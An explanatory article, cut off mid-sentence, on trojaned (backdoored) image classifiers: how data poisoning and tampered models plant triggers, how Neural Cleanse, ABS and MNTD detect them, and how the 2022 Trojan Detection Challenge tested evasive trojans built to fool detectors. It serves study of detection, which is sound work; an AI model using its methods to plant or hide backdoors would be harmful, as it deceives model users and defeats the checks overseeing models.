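# Evasive trojans and detectors they were not built to fool

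## Trojaned networks and the checking of whole models

A neural trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour in a trained neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The network behaves normally on all other inputs. Trojans are usually studied in image classifiers, which take a picture and output one label from a fixed list. For instance, a trojaned classifier of road signs labels them correctly unless someone sticks a yellow square on a stop sign, which makes it output "speed limit". The people who use the classifier do not know that the square has this effect.

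Trojan detectors are programs that examine a whole network, ideally before a buyer uses it, and give it a score. A high score means the network is probably trojaned. Detectors often do well on ordinary trojans. Evasive trojans are harder to detect because the attacker trains the network to resemble clean ones, and may check the result against a known set of detectors. A detector that the attacker never tried may still catch the trojan, and the disguise may not conceal the label that the trojan forces. Much of the evidence on both points comes from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2022 contest, and TrojAI, a US government research programme. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports TrojAI's results.

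### How a trojan gets into a classifier

An attacker can poison the training data by adding a few images that carry the trigger, each with the label the trojan should later force, so that the network learns the association along with its ordinary task. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, showed that this works even when the attacker knows nothing about the victim's network and has none of its training images. In one face-recognition experiment, they mixed 57 pictures of faces in a particular pair of purple sunglasses into a training set of around 600,000, about one image in 10,000. The trained network then identified more than 90% of test faces in those sunglasses as the person the attacker had chosen. They had in mind an insider on a data-collection team, who could add that many pictures unnoticed.

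The attacker can also supply a finished network. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described a user who pays an outside service to do the training, or who downloads a pre-trained network from an online repository and adapts it. In both cases the attacker controls training and can change anything about it, so long as the network has the expected architecture and works. Adapting a downloaded network does not necessarily remove the trojan. Gu and colleagues trojaned a classifier of American road signs and then retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs, as a user might. Accuracy on clean Swedish signs was 74.9%, slightly above the 72.7% of an untrojaned counterpart, but it fell to 61.6% when the trigger was present.

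Reese and colleagues add two more routes. An attacker can edit the weights (the numbers learned in training) directly, or change the architecture, for example by doctoring an activation function, which they say is less common.

To make a trojaned network resemble clean ones, an attacker must control its training. Someone who only adds poisoned images to another party's dataset does not have that control. The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge therefore assumed that the attacker releases a tampered network on a model-sharing library such as Hugging Face.

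It is unclear how often networks are trojaned outside the laboratory, but the little evidence available suggests it has been rare so far. Reese and colleagues reported no hidden triggers in the wild, and TrojAI's detection methods found no coordinated attack in models from public repositories. Other researchers did find models there that carried ordinary malicious code. Published detection figures therefore describe networks that researchers trojaned themselves.

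### Why test accuracy does not reveal it

Gu and colleagues wrote the user's check as a single inequality. The user holds back a validation set, D, of inputs with known labels, and accepts the network F only if

accuracy(F, D) ≥ a*,

where a* is a target that the user has set in advance. A competent attacker makes sure the network passes. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, an honest network erred on 0.50% of clean test images and a trojaned one on 0.48%. The trojaned network nonetheless gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of the digits that carried the trigger, a small bright mark in one corner.

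Gu and colleagues also trojaned three road-sign networks, each with a different sticker. The networks' average accuracies on clean signs were 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the honest network. All three labelled more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. But the network with the 87.1% average got only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs right, compared with 88.3% for the honest one. A user who had the honest network might have questioned that drop, but would not have needed the trojaned one.

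Checking a model on a validation set fails because the set contains no triggered images, and the user cannot add any without knowing the trigger. Guessing the trigger does not look promising. A black-and-white patch of 5 × 5 pixels has 2²⁵ possible patterns, about 34 million, and can sit in 576 positions on a 28 × 28 image, the size of the MNIST digits. That gives about 19 billion candidates for a single patch size. This count assumes that only the exact pattern in the exact place works, which is often false.

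### Triggers, target labels and specificity

A patch trigger overwrites a small region of the image, like the sticker on the stop sign. A blended trigger covers the whole image faintly. Chen and colleagues defined it by the formula

x′ = α·k + (1 − α)·x,

where x is the original image, k is a pattern of the same size, and α, the blend ratio, lies between 0 and 1. If α is 0.1, a pixel of brightness 200 that lies under a pattern pixel of brightness 50 becomes 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 200 = 185. The eye can easily miss a shift of that size, yet it is present across the picture. The contest used both types, with a fresh random pattern for each network.

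The target label is the class that the network outputs when the trigger is present. In an all-to-one attack, every triggered image gets the same target label. TrojAI's researchers call such a trigger global, and distinguish it from a class-conditional trigger, which works only on images of one source class, such as stop signs. The contest's trojans are all-to-one with a randomly chosen target, so each network has one target label to identify. A network with class-conditional triggers can have several. TrojAI put up to four triggers in a single network, each with its own source and target.

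Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to the target label. It needs a baseline because, on a ten-class problem, roughly a tenth of the test images may already belong to the target class, and a clean network would score near 10% if the tester left those images in. In its track for evasive trojans, the contest rejected submissions with an average ASR below 97%. Without a minimum like this, an attacker could escape detection by planting a trojan that barely works.

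Specificity is the degree to which only the intended trigger, and no similar pattern, sets off the trojan. Chen and colleagues measured an early version of it, the "attack success rate with a wrong key", which is the share of images with the wrong pattern that the network still assigns to the target label. They wrote that this rate should be 0% for an effective attack, so that a different pair of glasses, for example, has no effect. TrojAI's test team also sought specificity by including incorrect or non-functioning triggers in the training images, so that the network would not treat every odd patch as a trigger.

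A trojan with low specificity is much easier to find. If many patterns set it off, a tester can try random ones and watch the outputs, without having to search all 19 billion candidates. The Trojan Detection Challenge's *FAQ* gives this as the reason for including a detector that tests random patterns. Specificity also affects what counts as finding the trigger. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, point out that an attack can accidentally insert several triggers. A method that recovers one of the accidental ones would get a poor score even though it has found a working trigger.

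### What the defender has to work with

Mazeika and colleagues sort defences by what they examine. Input-level methods check individual inputs for signs of a trigger, typically after deployment. Dataset-level methods search the training data for poisoned examples. Model-level detectors check the network itself, without any triggered input.

Each kind of check suits a different defender. Someone who checks inputs may see the real trigger, but only once the attack is under way. Someone who checks training data must have access to it. Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organisations take theirs from vendors or open repositories, with little or no knowledge of how they were trained. The victim of a tampered model is in much the same position, which evasive trojans exploit.

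This defender has the network, including all its weights, and normally some clean data. The assumed amount of clean data varies. *Cassandra* (2020), which proposed an early detector, assumed that only a limited number of clean samples would be available. The contest let participants use all of the standard image collections, and its organisers did not consider a limit especially relevant or realistic. Some methods need no data. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) looks for an outlier in the network's final layer, and *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) classifies a network from its weights without using its outputs.

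The defender may also have example networks labeled as clean or trojaned, and can use them to train a meta-classifier, a classifier whose inputs are networks. TrojAI gave research teams 1,000 training networks for an image-classification round in June 2020, but only 12 for a round on large language models in April 2024. Contest participants received 1,000 and were not allowed to train more, so that teams with more computing power would not have an advantage. Outside a contest, a defender with enough hardware could train as many as it liked, but only with trojans it already knew how to build.

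The defender does not know the trigger or the target label and has no examples of triggered inputs. They can try every label, but *Cassandra* notes that the computation becomes a problem when there are hundreds of labels.

Clean networks also have faults that confuse detectors. According to Reese and colleagues, false positives were a major issue throughout TrojAI. A badly trained network that keeps mistaking one class for another can look trojaned. A sound network can also look trojaned when it is given an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered after training to make the network err. TrojAI's test team tried to reduce both problems by building accurate networks that resisted adversarial examples as far as was reasonable, but the research teams still had to filter out false alarms.

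### AUROC, worked by hand

The standard measure of a detector is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). As Mazeika and colleagues note, this is the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

Suppose a detector gives three clean networks scores of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60, and three trojaned networks scores of 0.30, 0.70 and 0.90. Pairing each trojaned network with each clean one gives nine comparisons.

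| Trojaned network's score | Above clean 0.20? | Above clean 0.35? | Above clean 0.60? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | yes | no | no |
| 0.70 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.90 | yes | yes | yes |

The trojaned network wins seven of the nine, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 78%. A tie would count as half a win.

AUROC does not use a cut-off, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but less so for deploying them. A user who rejects every network scoring above 0.50 would catch two of the three trojans and throw out one clean network. AUROC also does not depend on how common trojans are. About half the networks in the TrojAI and contest detection sets contain one. In a public repository where nearly every model is clean, a detector with a respectable AUROC could still raise mostly false alarms.

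AUROC can also fall below 50%, but an attacker does best at exactly 50%, because a defender can reverse a lower result by treating low scores as suspicious. If the clean scores stay the same and the trojaned ones become 0.10, 0.30 and 0.40 (also invented), the trojaned networks score higher in three of the nine comparisons, an AUROC of 33%. Reversing the scores raises it to 67%.

The contest scored target-label prediction by accuracy, the share of trojaned networks for which a method identifies the correct label. A random guess is right 10% of the time with ten labels and 1% with a hundred. A method could do well at detecting trojans and badly at identifying their target labels, or the reverse, so claims that a trojan evades detection and that it hides its label need separate evidence.

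### Three degrees of test

An AUROC near 50% on evasive trojans can mean different things, depending on whether the detector's builder had examples of those trojans and whether the attacker had access to the detector.

The mildest test uses a fixed detector, whose rule and settings were chosen before the evasive trojans existed. The contest's random-trigger check was of this type. An attacker with a copy of such a detector can adjust a network until its score looks ordinary, but this evasion may be shallow. In the invented example with an AUROC of 33%, the attacker has pushed the trojaned scores below those of most clean networks. The fixed detector fails, although the quantity it measures still partly separates the two groups.

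A harder test is to retrain the same kind of detector on the evasive networks, using the same measurements. The contest did this with MNTD, a meta-classifier. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page, the evaluation server trained it on each team's own submission together with clean networks that the team had not seen. Retraining can overcome shallow evasion, because a detector that learns from examples can pick up a reversed score or a shifted threshold. If the AUROC stays near 50% after retraining, the measurements probably carry little usable information, at least with that many examples to learn from. The test favors the defender, because each team submitted 200 trojaned networks and a real buyer is unlikely to have that many from one attacker.

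The remaining test uses a new kind of detector that measures something different, such as the weights when the earlier detector used only outputs. The new detector must be held out, meaning that it played no part in making or selecting the trojans, but the method may have been published years earlier. Contest teams could submit to the validation server five times a day, so a detector on that server could influence which trojans a team finally entered even if the team never trained against it.

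A retrained version of a detector may catch trojaned networks that fooled the original. Networks that also fool the retrained version match clean ones only in what that detector measures, and they may differ plainly in other ways. A new kind of detector will not necessarily do better, though, because a broad enough resemblance to clean networks could weaken even detectors the attacker had never heard of. Only tests on those detectors can show whether it does.

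Each degree therefore needs its own AUROC, preferably next to the same detector's AUROC on ordinary trojans. A detector that scores 60% on both was weak from the start, so its low score is not evidence of evasion. It also matters whether the new kind of detector had labelled examples of the evasive trojans to learn from. If it did, a high score shows that a defender with such examples could tell evasive trojans from clean networks. A buyer with a single suspicious network needs a detector that works without them.

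## How the standard detectors reach a verdict

Mazeika and colleagues chose Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD as baselines for their 2022 contest, which they counted among the strongest and best-known detectors of the time. In the evasive trojans track, they scored entries with MNTD and two much simpler checks, one of a network's accuracy on clean images and one of its response to wrong triggers.

None of these detectors has access to the real trigger, so each one measures a side effect that trojans usually have. A trojan without that side effect scores like a clean network, even if the detector works well on other trojans.

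### Accuracy on clean images

The accuracy-based check measures a network's accuracy on clean test images and treats low accuracy as suspicious. It is more sensitive than a buyer's check against a fixed target because it compares the network with many clean networks of the same design, so a difference of a fraction of a percentage point can count.

Trojaned networks often do lose a fraction of a point, probably because they have to learn an extra task with the same weights. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), trained clean and trojaned classifiers for four tasks, with these accuracies on clean images:

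| Task | Clean network | Trojaned network |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.88% | 98.54% |
| German traffic signs | 96.83% | 96.51% |
| Faces from YouTube videos | 98.14% | 97.50% |
| Faces of public figures | 98.31% | 95.69% |

The gap can be smaller than this or even reverse. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which introduced MNTD, reported accuracies of 98.47% for clean MNIST networks, 98.35% for networks with a patch trigger and 98.24% for networks with a blended one. On recordings of spoken commands, networks with blended triggers scored slightly higher than clean ones, at 83.56% against 83.43%, so a check that treats low accuracy as suspicious would rate the clean networks as more suspicious.

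Whether a gap is useful depends on how much clean networks differ among themselves. As an invented example, suppose that clean digit classifiers trained from different random starting points score between 98.8% and 99.0%. A trojaned one at 98.5% would stand out, but it would not if the clean ones ranged from 98.3% to 99.2%. The contest favoured detection because the organisers had trained 600 clean MNIST networks and could compare the entries with networks from the same source. A buyer rarely has such networks.

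The check therefore works only if planting a trojan lowers accuracy by more than clean networks vary by chance. If the attacker avoids that drop, the AUROC falls to about 50%.

### Response to wrong triggers

The specificity-based check applies patterns other than the trigger and measures how the network responds. In a hypothetical test, a tester stamps a different random 5 × 5 patch on each of 1,000 handwritten digits, 100 of each digit. A clean network should still classify most of them correctly, so each label comes up about 100 times. If a network labels 400 of the images as 7, the random patches are evidently pushing it toward that label. The tester can turn these counts into a score in several ways, such as taking the share of the most common label. The tester does not need any example networks.

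Some trojans also respond strongly to patterns other than their trigger. Wang and colleagues examined two face-recognition networks that an earlier group had trojaned with triggers covering 7% of the image. They found far smaller patterns, in a different place and visually unlike the triggers, that still forced the target label on more than 97.5% of images. They attributed this to the attack, which tunes particular neurons and so leaves the network open to a wider range of patterns. In networks trojaned by poisoning the training data, the patterns they found looked much more like the real trigger. Random patches would probably set off those trojans less often.

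The signal disappears if the network has learned to ignore patterns other than its trigger. Mazeika and colleagues trained the contest's own trojaned networks to behave normally on images with an incorrect trigger. A random-patch test should give much the same result on these networks as on clean ones, even though the real trigger works almost every time. The test could also raise a false alarm on a clean network that favours one label whenever an image looks odd.

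### Neural Cleanse and the search for a trigger

Random patches are an inefficient way to find a trigger because the tester learns little from a miss. Trigger inversion uses the network to guide the search. Neural networks are differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a small change to each pixel would shift the output towards a chosen label. It can then adjust the pixels slightly to move the output towards that label, and repeat. Tao, Shen and colleagues note in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* that most methods of this kind, including the one in ABS, build on Neural Cleanse.

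Wang and colleagues reasoned that a trojan creates a shortcut. Making a clean network classify every image as a 7 requires changing a good deal of each image. If the network has a trojan that leads to 7, adding the trigger is enough, so the smallest change that works is no larger than the trigger. Their method, Neural Cleanse, estimates this smallest change for each label.

A candidate trigger consists of a pattern, Δ, which holds the colours, and a mask, m, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. Stamping it on an image x produces

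x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

A pixel with mask value 0 keeps its original colour, and a pixel with mask value 1 takes the colour of the pattern. For a label y, the search looks for the m and Δ that minimise

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

over a set of clean images. Here f(x′) is the network's output on the stamped image, and ℓ is an error measure (cross-entropy) that falls as the network becomes more confident in y. The term |m| is the sum of all the mask values, which is 16 for a solid 4 × 4 patch, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises size. Without this penalty, the search could cover each image with a picture of a 7. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ as the search ran so that the pattern still gave the label y to more than 99% of the images.

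The search produces one mask for each label. Neural Cleanse then tests whether any mask is abnormally small. The following ten sizes are invented:

| Label | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 52 | 61 | 48 | 57 | 66 | 14 | 55 | 63 | 50 | 59 |
| Distance from the median | 4 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 10 | 42 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

In order of size, the middle two masks are 55 and 57, so the median is 56. The middle two distances are 5 and 6, so the median distance, known as the median absolute deviation, is 5.5. Neural Cleanse multiplies this by 1.4826, a constant that makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. The result is 8.15. Each label's anomaly index is its distance divided by 8.15:

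- label 5: 42 / 8.15 = 5.2
- label 4: 10 / 8.15 = 1.2
- label 2: 8 / 8.15 = 1.0

The method flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, so it would report a trojan with target label 5. The median is useful because one extreme value hardly moves it. If the method used the mean and standard deviation instead, label 5 would be less than three standard deviations from the mean, because its own small mask inflates the standard deviation.

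Under this rule, a mask is an outlier only if its size is below 56 − 2 × 8.15 = 39.7. If the mask for label 5 had been 42, it would still have been the smallest of the ten, but its index would have been 1.7 and the network would have passed as clean.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six trojaned networks and their six clean counterparts. All the trojaned networks had an index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2. The recovered masks were often close in size to the real triggers: 12.0 against 16 on MNIST, 14.7 against 16 on traffic signs, and 22.8 against 25 on the YouTube faces. Twelve networks are a small sample, though, and the method was less exact at identifying the target label. In the trojaned YouTube network, which distinguishes 1,283 people, it flagged 23 labels besides the real target. Checking that network took 5.2 hours, at 14.6 seconds per label. Wang and colleagues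 cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping each search early and finishing only a subset of the labels, chiefly the most suspicious.

### Where trigger inversion fails

The outlier test assumes that the trigger is small compared with the changes that clean labels require. When Wang and colleagues enlarged a white square on 32 × 32 traffic-sign images, the method stopped detecting it beyond 14 × 14 pixels. The largest triggers they could detect covered 18% of the image on MNIST and 39% on the YouTube faces. They explained that with more labels, it takes a larger change to push every image into a clean label. The test measures size by summing the mask values, so a blended trigger can count as large even if it is hard to see. At a blend ratio of 0.1 on a 28 × 28 image, every mask value is 0.1 and the sum is 78.4, compared with 64 for a solid 8 × 8 patch. The search may still find a smaller trigger that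 works.

The test also assumes that most labels are clean, since otherwise the median shifts. Detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign labels were trojan targets, although the search still recovered the triggers. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger shifts every class to another, such as each digit to the next, so no label has a shortcut from all the others. For such trojans, Xu and colleagues measured an AUROC for Neural Cleanse of 51.46% on MNIST and 52.34% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Class-conditional triggers cause a related problem. Wang and colleagues proposed searching every pair of source and target labels, which multiplies the work by the number of labels, and showed that this worked for one pair on MNIST.

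A detector can miss even a small trigger that leads to a single label if its search settles on the wrong pattern. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, trojaned a CIFAR-10 classifier to label images with a yellow rectangle as "airplane". Neural Cleanse recovered something close to the rectangle in 60% of attempts and a pattern that probably represented an airplane's wing in the other 40%, depending on the random starting point. Detection also depends on the amount of clean data. For triggers that covered 6% of the image, the detection rate was around 67% with all 50,000 training images and 20% with ten images, one for each label.

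Tao and colleagues traced part of the problem to Neural Cleanse's formula, which multiplies the mask by the pattern. Searching for both at once creates many local optima, where any small change makes the result worse even though a much better solution exists elsewhere. Their method drops the mask and penalises the change to each pixel directly. On a classifier trained normally on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, Neural Cleanse had to alter about 27,000 pixels to get 28% of sea turtle images classified as kangaroos. The newer method altered 822 pixels and succeeded on 70%.

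No one had planted a trojan in that classifier. Tao and colleagues call such patterns natural backdoors. Their example is a person who wears the same unusual glasses in every training photograph, so that the glasses alone come to identify them. A better search can therefore shrink the masks of clean labels as well as trojaned ones, so it helps a detector only if it shrinks the trojaned ones more.

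High specificity probably makes inversion harder as well. The search can improve a pattern only if a partly correct one shifts the output a little. If the network responds only to a near-exact copy of the trigger, the search may have almost nothing to follow until it has nearly found the trigger.

Later methods guide the search in other ways. *DISTIL Data Free Inversion of Suspicious Trojan Inputs via Latent Diffusion* (Mirzaei, 2025) needs no clean images. It starts from random noise and refines it into a pattern that moves the classifier towards the suspected target, using a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into pictures in small steps. It adds fresh noise at each step to keep the search away from ordinary adversarial perturbations, which also work on clean networks.

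### ABS and single neurons

ABS (artificial brain stimulation) tests neurons inside the network. It is named after a medical technique that applies an electric current to part of a brain to observe the effect. Liu and colleagues argued that training on triggered images teaches a network to treat the trigger as a strong feature of the target label, and that one or a few neurons come to represent this feature. Setting such a neuron to the value it takes when the trigger is present should push the network towards the target label on any image.

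ABS first runs the network on a clean image and records every neuron's activation, the number it passes to the next layer. It then varies one neuron's activation over a range while holding the rest of its layer at the recorded values. This gives a curve for each label showing how the label's output depends on that activation. In the paper's illustration, a neuron has an activation of 20 on a clean image, and the output for the target label is 0.1. At an activation of 70, the output jumps to 1.2 and the network predicts the target label.

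The peak can be narrow, so ABS could miss it by sampling too coarsely. With the common ReLU activation function, the curves consist of straight segments and can be calculated exactly. But the worst-case amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of layers, and the exact calculation took hours on a complex network. Liu and colleagues therefore sampled the curves and added points wherever three neighbouring samples did not lie on a line.

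A neuron can also raise a label's output because it represents a real feature, such as a wing. ABS uses two rules to help separate these neurons from trojaned ones. For each neuron and label, it takes the smallest rise across all the clean images, since a trojan should work on every image. It then scores the neuron by the difference between its most-raised label and the next one. Suppose that neuron A's smallest rises are 9 for label 0 and 8 for label 7, while neuron B's are 6 for label 3 and 1 for the next label. Neuron A scores 1 and neuron B scores 5, so ABS ranks B as more suspicious, even though A has the larger effect. A feature that two classes share would produce a neuron like A.

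A high score is only grounds for suspicion, because there may be no real image that produces that activation. ABS therefore searches for an input pattern that does. The search resembles the one in Neural Cleanse, but it targets a particular neuron and range of activations, which makes it less likely to settle on an ordinary feature. According to Liu and colleagues, the search tends to fail on benign neurons because an input cannot easily change their activations without also changing those of other neurons. If the search succeeds, ABS stamps the pattern on the clean images and reports a trojan if they all receive the same label.

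Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 trojaned and 144 clean networks across seven architectures and six datasets. It detected over 90% of the trojans in most settings with only one clean image per label. Because the stimulation step does not depend on the size of the trigger, ABS could also find large triggers, as well as some that were not fixed patterns, such as an Instagram filter applied to the whole photograph. They also scanned 30 downloaded networks and found suspicious behaviour in at least one, though this does not establish an attack because a natural backdoor could look the same.

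The central assumption of ABS is that stimulating one neuron is enough to raise the output for the target label. Liu and colleagues wrote that this held for the attacks they studied but might not hold for more advanced ones. ABS could stimulate groups instead, but a layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs, and larger groups are far more numerous. Experiments on removing trojans by Wang and colleagues give some reason for caution. They found that the 1% of neurons most closely associated with the trigger were enough to run the trojan, but in a traffic-sign network they had to disable close to 30% to stop it. This redundancy does not defeat ABS as long as one of the neurons is sufficient alone, but a trojan that needs many neurons to act together would.

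ABS also assumes that each target label has a single trigger and that this trigger works on images of every class. If the trigger only works on stop signs, the rise will be small on the other images, and ABS will miss the trigger because it uses the smallest rise.

### MNTD and learning from examples

Neural Cleanse and ABS each assume that trojans affect a network in a particular way. MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection) is a meta-classifier that instead learns from examples to tell trojaned networks from clean ones. It needs only the suspect network's outputs, so it can check a network that the defender can query through an online service but cannot inspect internally.

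The defender first trains shadow networks, which do the same task as the suspect network. Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 trojaned shadow networks. They gave the defender only 2% of the original training data and the attacker 50%, so the shadow networks were poor classifiers. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy was 39.31%, against 61.34% for clean networks trained on the attacker's data. But the defender uses the shadow networks only to learn how a trojan changes a network's outputs, and apparently even poor classifiers are good enough for that.

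Shadow networks that all carried the same kind of trojan might teach the meta-classifier to recognise that kind only. Xu and colleagues therefore drew the trojans at random from a broad family, which they called the jumbo distribution. Each trojan has the form

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)·t + α·x),

where m marks the pixels that the trigger covers, t is its pattern, and α is its transparency. (This α is the share of the original image that remains, so it is the opposite of the blend ratio in Chen and colleagues' formula.) A small m with α at 0 is a solid patch. If m covers the whole image and α is 0.9, the trigger is a faint overlay. Each shadow network got its own random position, pattern, transparency and target label, and a share of poisoned images between 5% and 50%. On the image tasks, four in five triggers were squares of between 2 × 2 and 5 × 5 pixels, and the rest covered the whole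 image.

MNTD feeds a network ten inputs, called queries, and joins the outputs into one list for a meta-classifier, a small two-layer network. With ten labels, the list has 100 numbers. Clean and trojaned networks behave alike on most inputs, so arbitrary queries carry little information. MNTD therefore starts with random noise and adjusts the queries' pixels by gradient descent while training the meta-classifier, so that both help separate clean shadow networks from trojaned ones. Without this tuning, the AUROC dropped by as much as 30% in the worst case. *Universal Litmus Patterns: Revealing Backdoor Attacks in CNNs* (Kolouri, 2020) tuned queries in a similar way and reported AUROCs close to 100% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 94% on Tiny-ImageNet.

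Preparing MNTD for MNIST took about 14 hours, nearly all of it spent on the shadow networks. Scoring a suspect network then took 2.6 milliseconds. MNTD's average AUROC was above 97% across nine combinations of task and trigger, which included images, speech, electricity records and film reviews. This performance depended on including trojaned networks in the training examples. When Xu and colleagues trained a version on clean shadow networks alone, so that it could only judge whether a network was unusual, AUROC on MNIST patches fell from 99.77% to 61.63%.

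They then tested MNTD on trigger shapes that were not in the jumbo distribution:

| Trigger shape | AUROC on MNIST | AUROC on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 96.73% | 89.38% |
| Corners | 98.74% | 93.09% |
| Diagonal | 99.80% | 97.57% |
| Heart | 99.01% | 93.82% |
| Watermark | 99.93% | 97.32% |

These shapes alter many more pixels than a 5 × 5 square, so the results are good evidence that MNTD does not depend on the exact shape. However, MNTD's training included some large triggers, since a fifth of the shadow trojans covered the whole image.

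MNTD also generalised to other goals and methods of attack. On all-to-all trojans, which were absent from its training, it reached an AUROC of 99.95% on MNIST and 98.62% on CIFAR-10. For trojans that an attacker inserts by modifying a finished network, without poisoning its original training data, the AUROC ranged from 92.78% to 99.99%. MNTD did less well on unfamiliar architectures. Xu and colleagues trained it on five designs of cat-and-dog classifier and tested it on a sixth, and the AUROC ranged from 81.25% to 89.84%, depending on which design they left out. Each of these figures comes from only 16 clean and 16 trojaned networks, so the differences between designs may be noise. Shadow networks trained on a different image collection worked nearly as well for MNIST patches, at 98.82%, but for CIFAR-10 patches the AUROC fell from 91.95% to 83.41%.

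MNTD relies on clean and trojaned networks giving different outputs on its ten queries. It assumes that the suspect's trojan shifts those outputs in a way the shadow trojans also do. If the trojan is of an unfamiliar type, the defender can add that type to the training set, as the contest's server did with the entries. Adding it does not help if the trojaned networks give the same outputs as clean ones on every query the tuning can find. None of the generalisation tests covered that case, because all the trojans came from attacks that were not designed to match clean networks' outputs.

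Xu and colleagues considered an attacker who has a complete copy of MNTD, including the queries and the meta-classifier's weights. Such an attacker could always produce a trojaned network that MNTD classified as clean, with a negligible loss of accuracy and attack success rate. In response, they proposed a randomised version, MNTD-robust. The defender gives the meta-classifier random weights, keeps them fixed, and tunes only the queries to suit them. Drawing new weights for each round of checking produces new queries, and the defender can reuse the shadow networks, which take most of the time.

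In the test of MNTD-robust, the attacker knew the whole procedure except the defender's random weights. The attacker drew different weights, tuned queries to match, and built trojaned networks that evaded the resulting detector. The defender's detector still caught most of them. On CIFAR-10 patches, AUROC fell from 96.97% on ordinary trojans to 94.83% on the evasive ones. It fell further for blended triggers, from 99.54% to 81.86% on MNIST and from 84.39% to 75.60% on CIFAR-10. The average AUROC on evasive trojans over all nine combinations was 89%.

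A network that passed one copy of the detector therefore often failed another, which suggests that the evasion depended largely on one particular set of queries. Random weights are a sensible defence against an attacker who relies on guessing the queries, but they offer no obvious protection against one who tries to make the network resemble clean networks in general. Xu and colleagues did not test the second kind of attacker.

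## The evasive-trojan contest of 2022

In 2022, the Trojan Detection Challenge tested the kind of attacker that Xu and colleagues had left out, one who tries to make trojaned networks resemble clean ones in general. The contest was part of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Teams in most tracks detected or analysed trojans that the organisers had planted, but in the Evasive Trojans Track they planted the trojans themselves and the organisers' server tried to detect them.

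On the Trojan Detection Challenge's home page, the organisers asked, "How hard is it to detect hidden functionality that is trying to stay hidden?" At the time, detectors often exceeded 90% AUROC on existing trojans, but theoretical work suggested that, in simple cases, an attacker could plant trojans that were practically undetectable. The organisers hoped to learn whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

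According to Mazeika and colleagues, 193 teams joined the contest, and 70 of them made a total of 1,210 submissions across all tracks. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, provided the prize money. The Trojan Detection Challenge's *Prizes* page lists prizes of $5,000, $2,000 and $1,000 for the top three teams in the evasive track, out of a pool of $50,000.

### What a team had to submit

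The organisers trained 600 clean MNIST digit classifiers, all small five-layer convolutional networks, and divided them into three sets of 200. Teams could download the first set. The organisers kept the other two on the server and compared entries with one during the validation phase and with the other during the final test.

All 600 networks came from the same source, so a team could use its own 200 to estimate what the server's networks would be like. A real attacker would have to guess which clean networks a defender might use for comparison.

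Each entry consisted of 200 trojaned networks. The organisers specified each network's trigger and target label, so teams could not pick triggers that were unusually easy to hide. Teams could train the networks however they liked.

The server rejected any entry with an average ASR below 97%, measured on a test set in which every image carried the trigger. Because the limit applied to the average, a few weak trojans could get through. For example, an entry with 190 networks at 99% and ten at 60% would pass with an average of 97.05%.

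The rules set no minimum accuracy on clean images. A minimum was not really needed because one of the three detectors was based on accuracy, so an entry that classified ordinary digits badly would be easy to detect.

The validation phase opened on 19 July and the test phase on 17 October, according to the contest page, the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Evasive Trojans Track* (2022). During validation, a team could submit up to five times a day, or about 450 times in all. Few teams can have come close to that, since active teams averaged about 17 submissions across the contest. In *Test phase has started*, co-organiser mmazeika (2022) told teams that in the test phase they could make only five submissions in total, would not see their scores, and would be ranked by their best submission. The organisers had released separate specifications for the test phase a few days earlier (mmazeika, 2022,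 *Test Phase Attack Specifications Are Available!*), so teams needed a method that worked on new triggers and could not simply resubmit the networks they had refined over the summer.

The teams also had the organisers' evaluation code and could test their networks themselves as often as they wanted, so none of the three detectors was held out. A good score showed that a team had evaded detectors it knew about and could practise against.

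### How the server scored an entry

Two of the detectors, the accuracy-based and specificity-based checks, needed no training.

A classifier outputs a probability for each label. The specificity check averages these probabilities over many images that carry random triggers, giving a list p₁, …, p₁₀ for the ten digits, and then computes the entropy of the list:

H = −(p₁·ln p₁ + … + p₁₀·ln p₁₀).

Entropy is high when the probabilities are spread evenly and low when they are concentrated on a few labels. The Trojan Detection Challenge's rules define the suspicion score as −H, where H is the entropy. If random triggers leave the predictions evenly spread, with 10% for each digit, H is 2.30 and the score is −2.30. If they push 40% of the probability to the digit 7 and split the rest equally among the other nine, H is 1.99 and the score is −1.99. The second network is more suspicious because its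 score is higher.

The third detector was MNTD, which the server retrained for each entry on the team's networks and the clean ones it had kept back. If the server had then tested MNTD on the same networks, a high AUROC might only have meant that the detector had memorised them. The server therefore used five-fold cross-validation:

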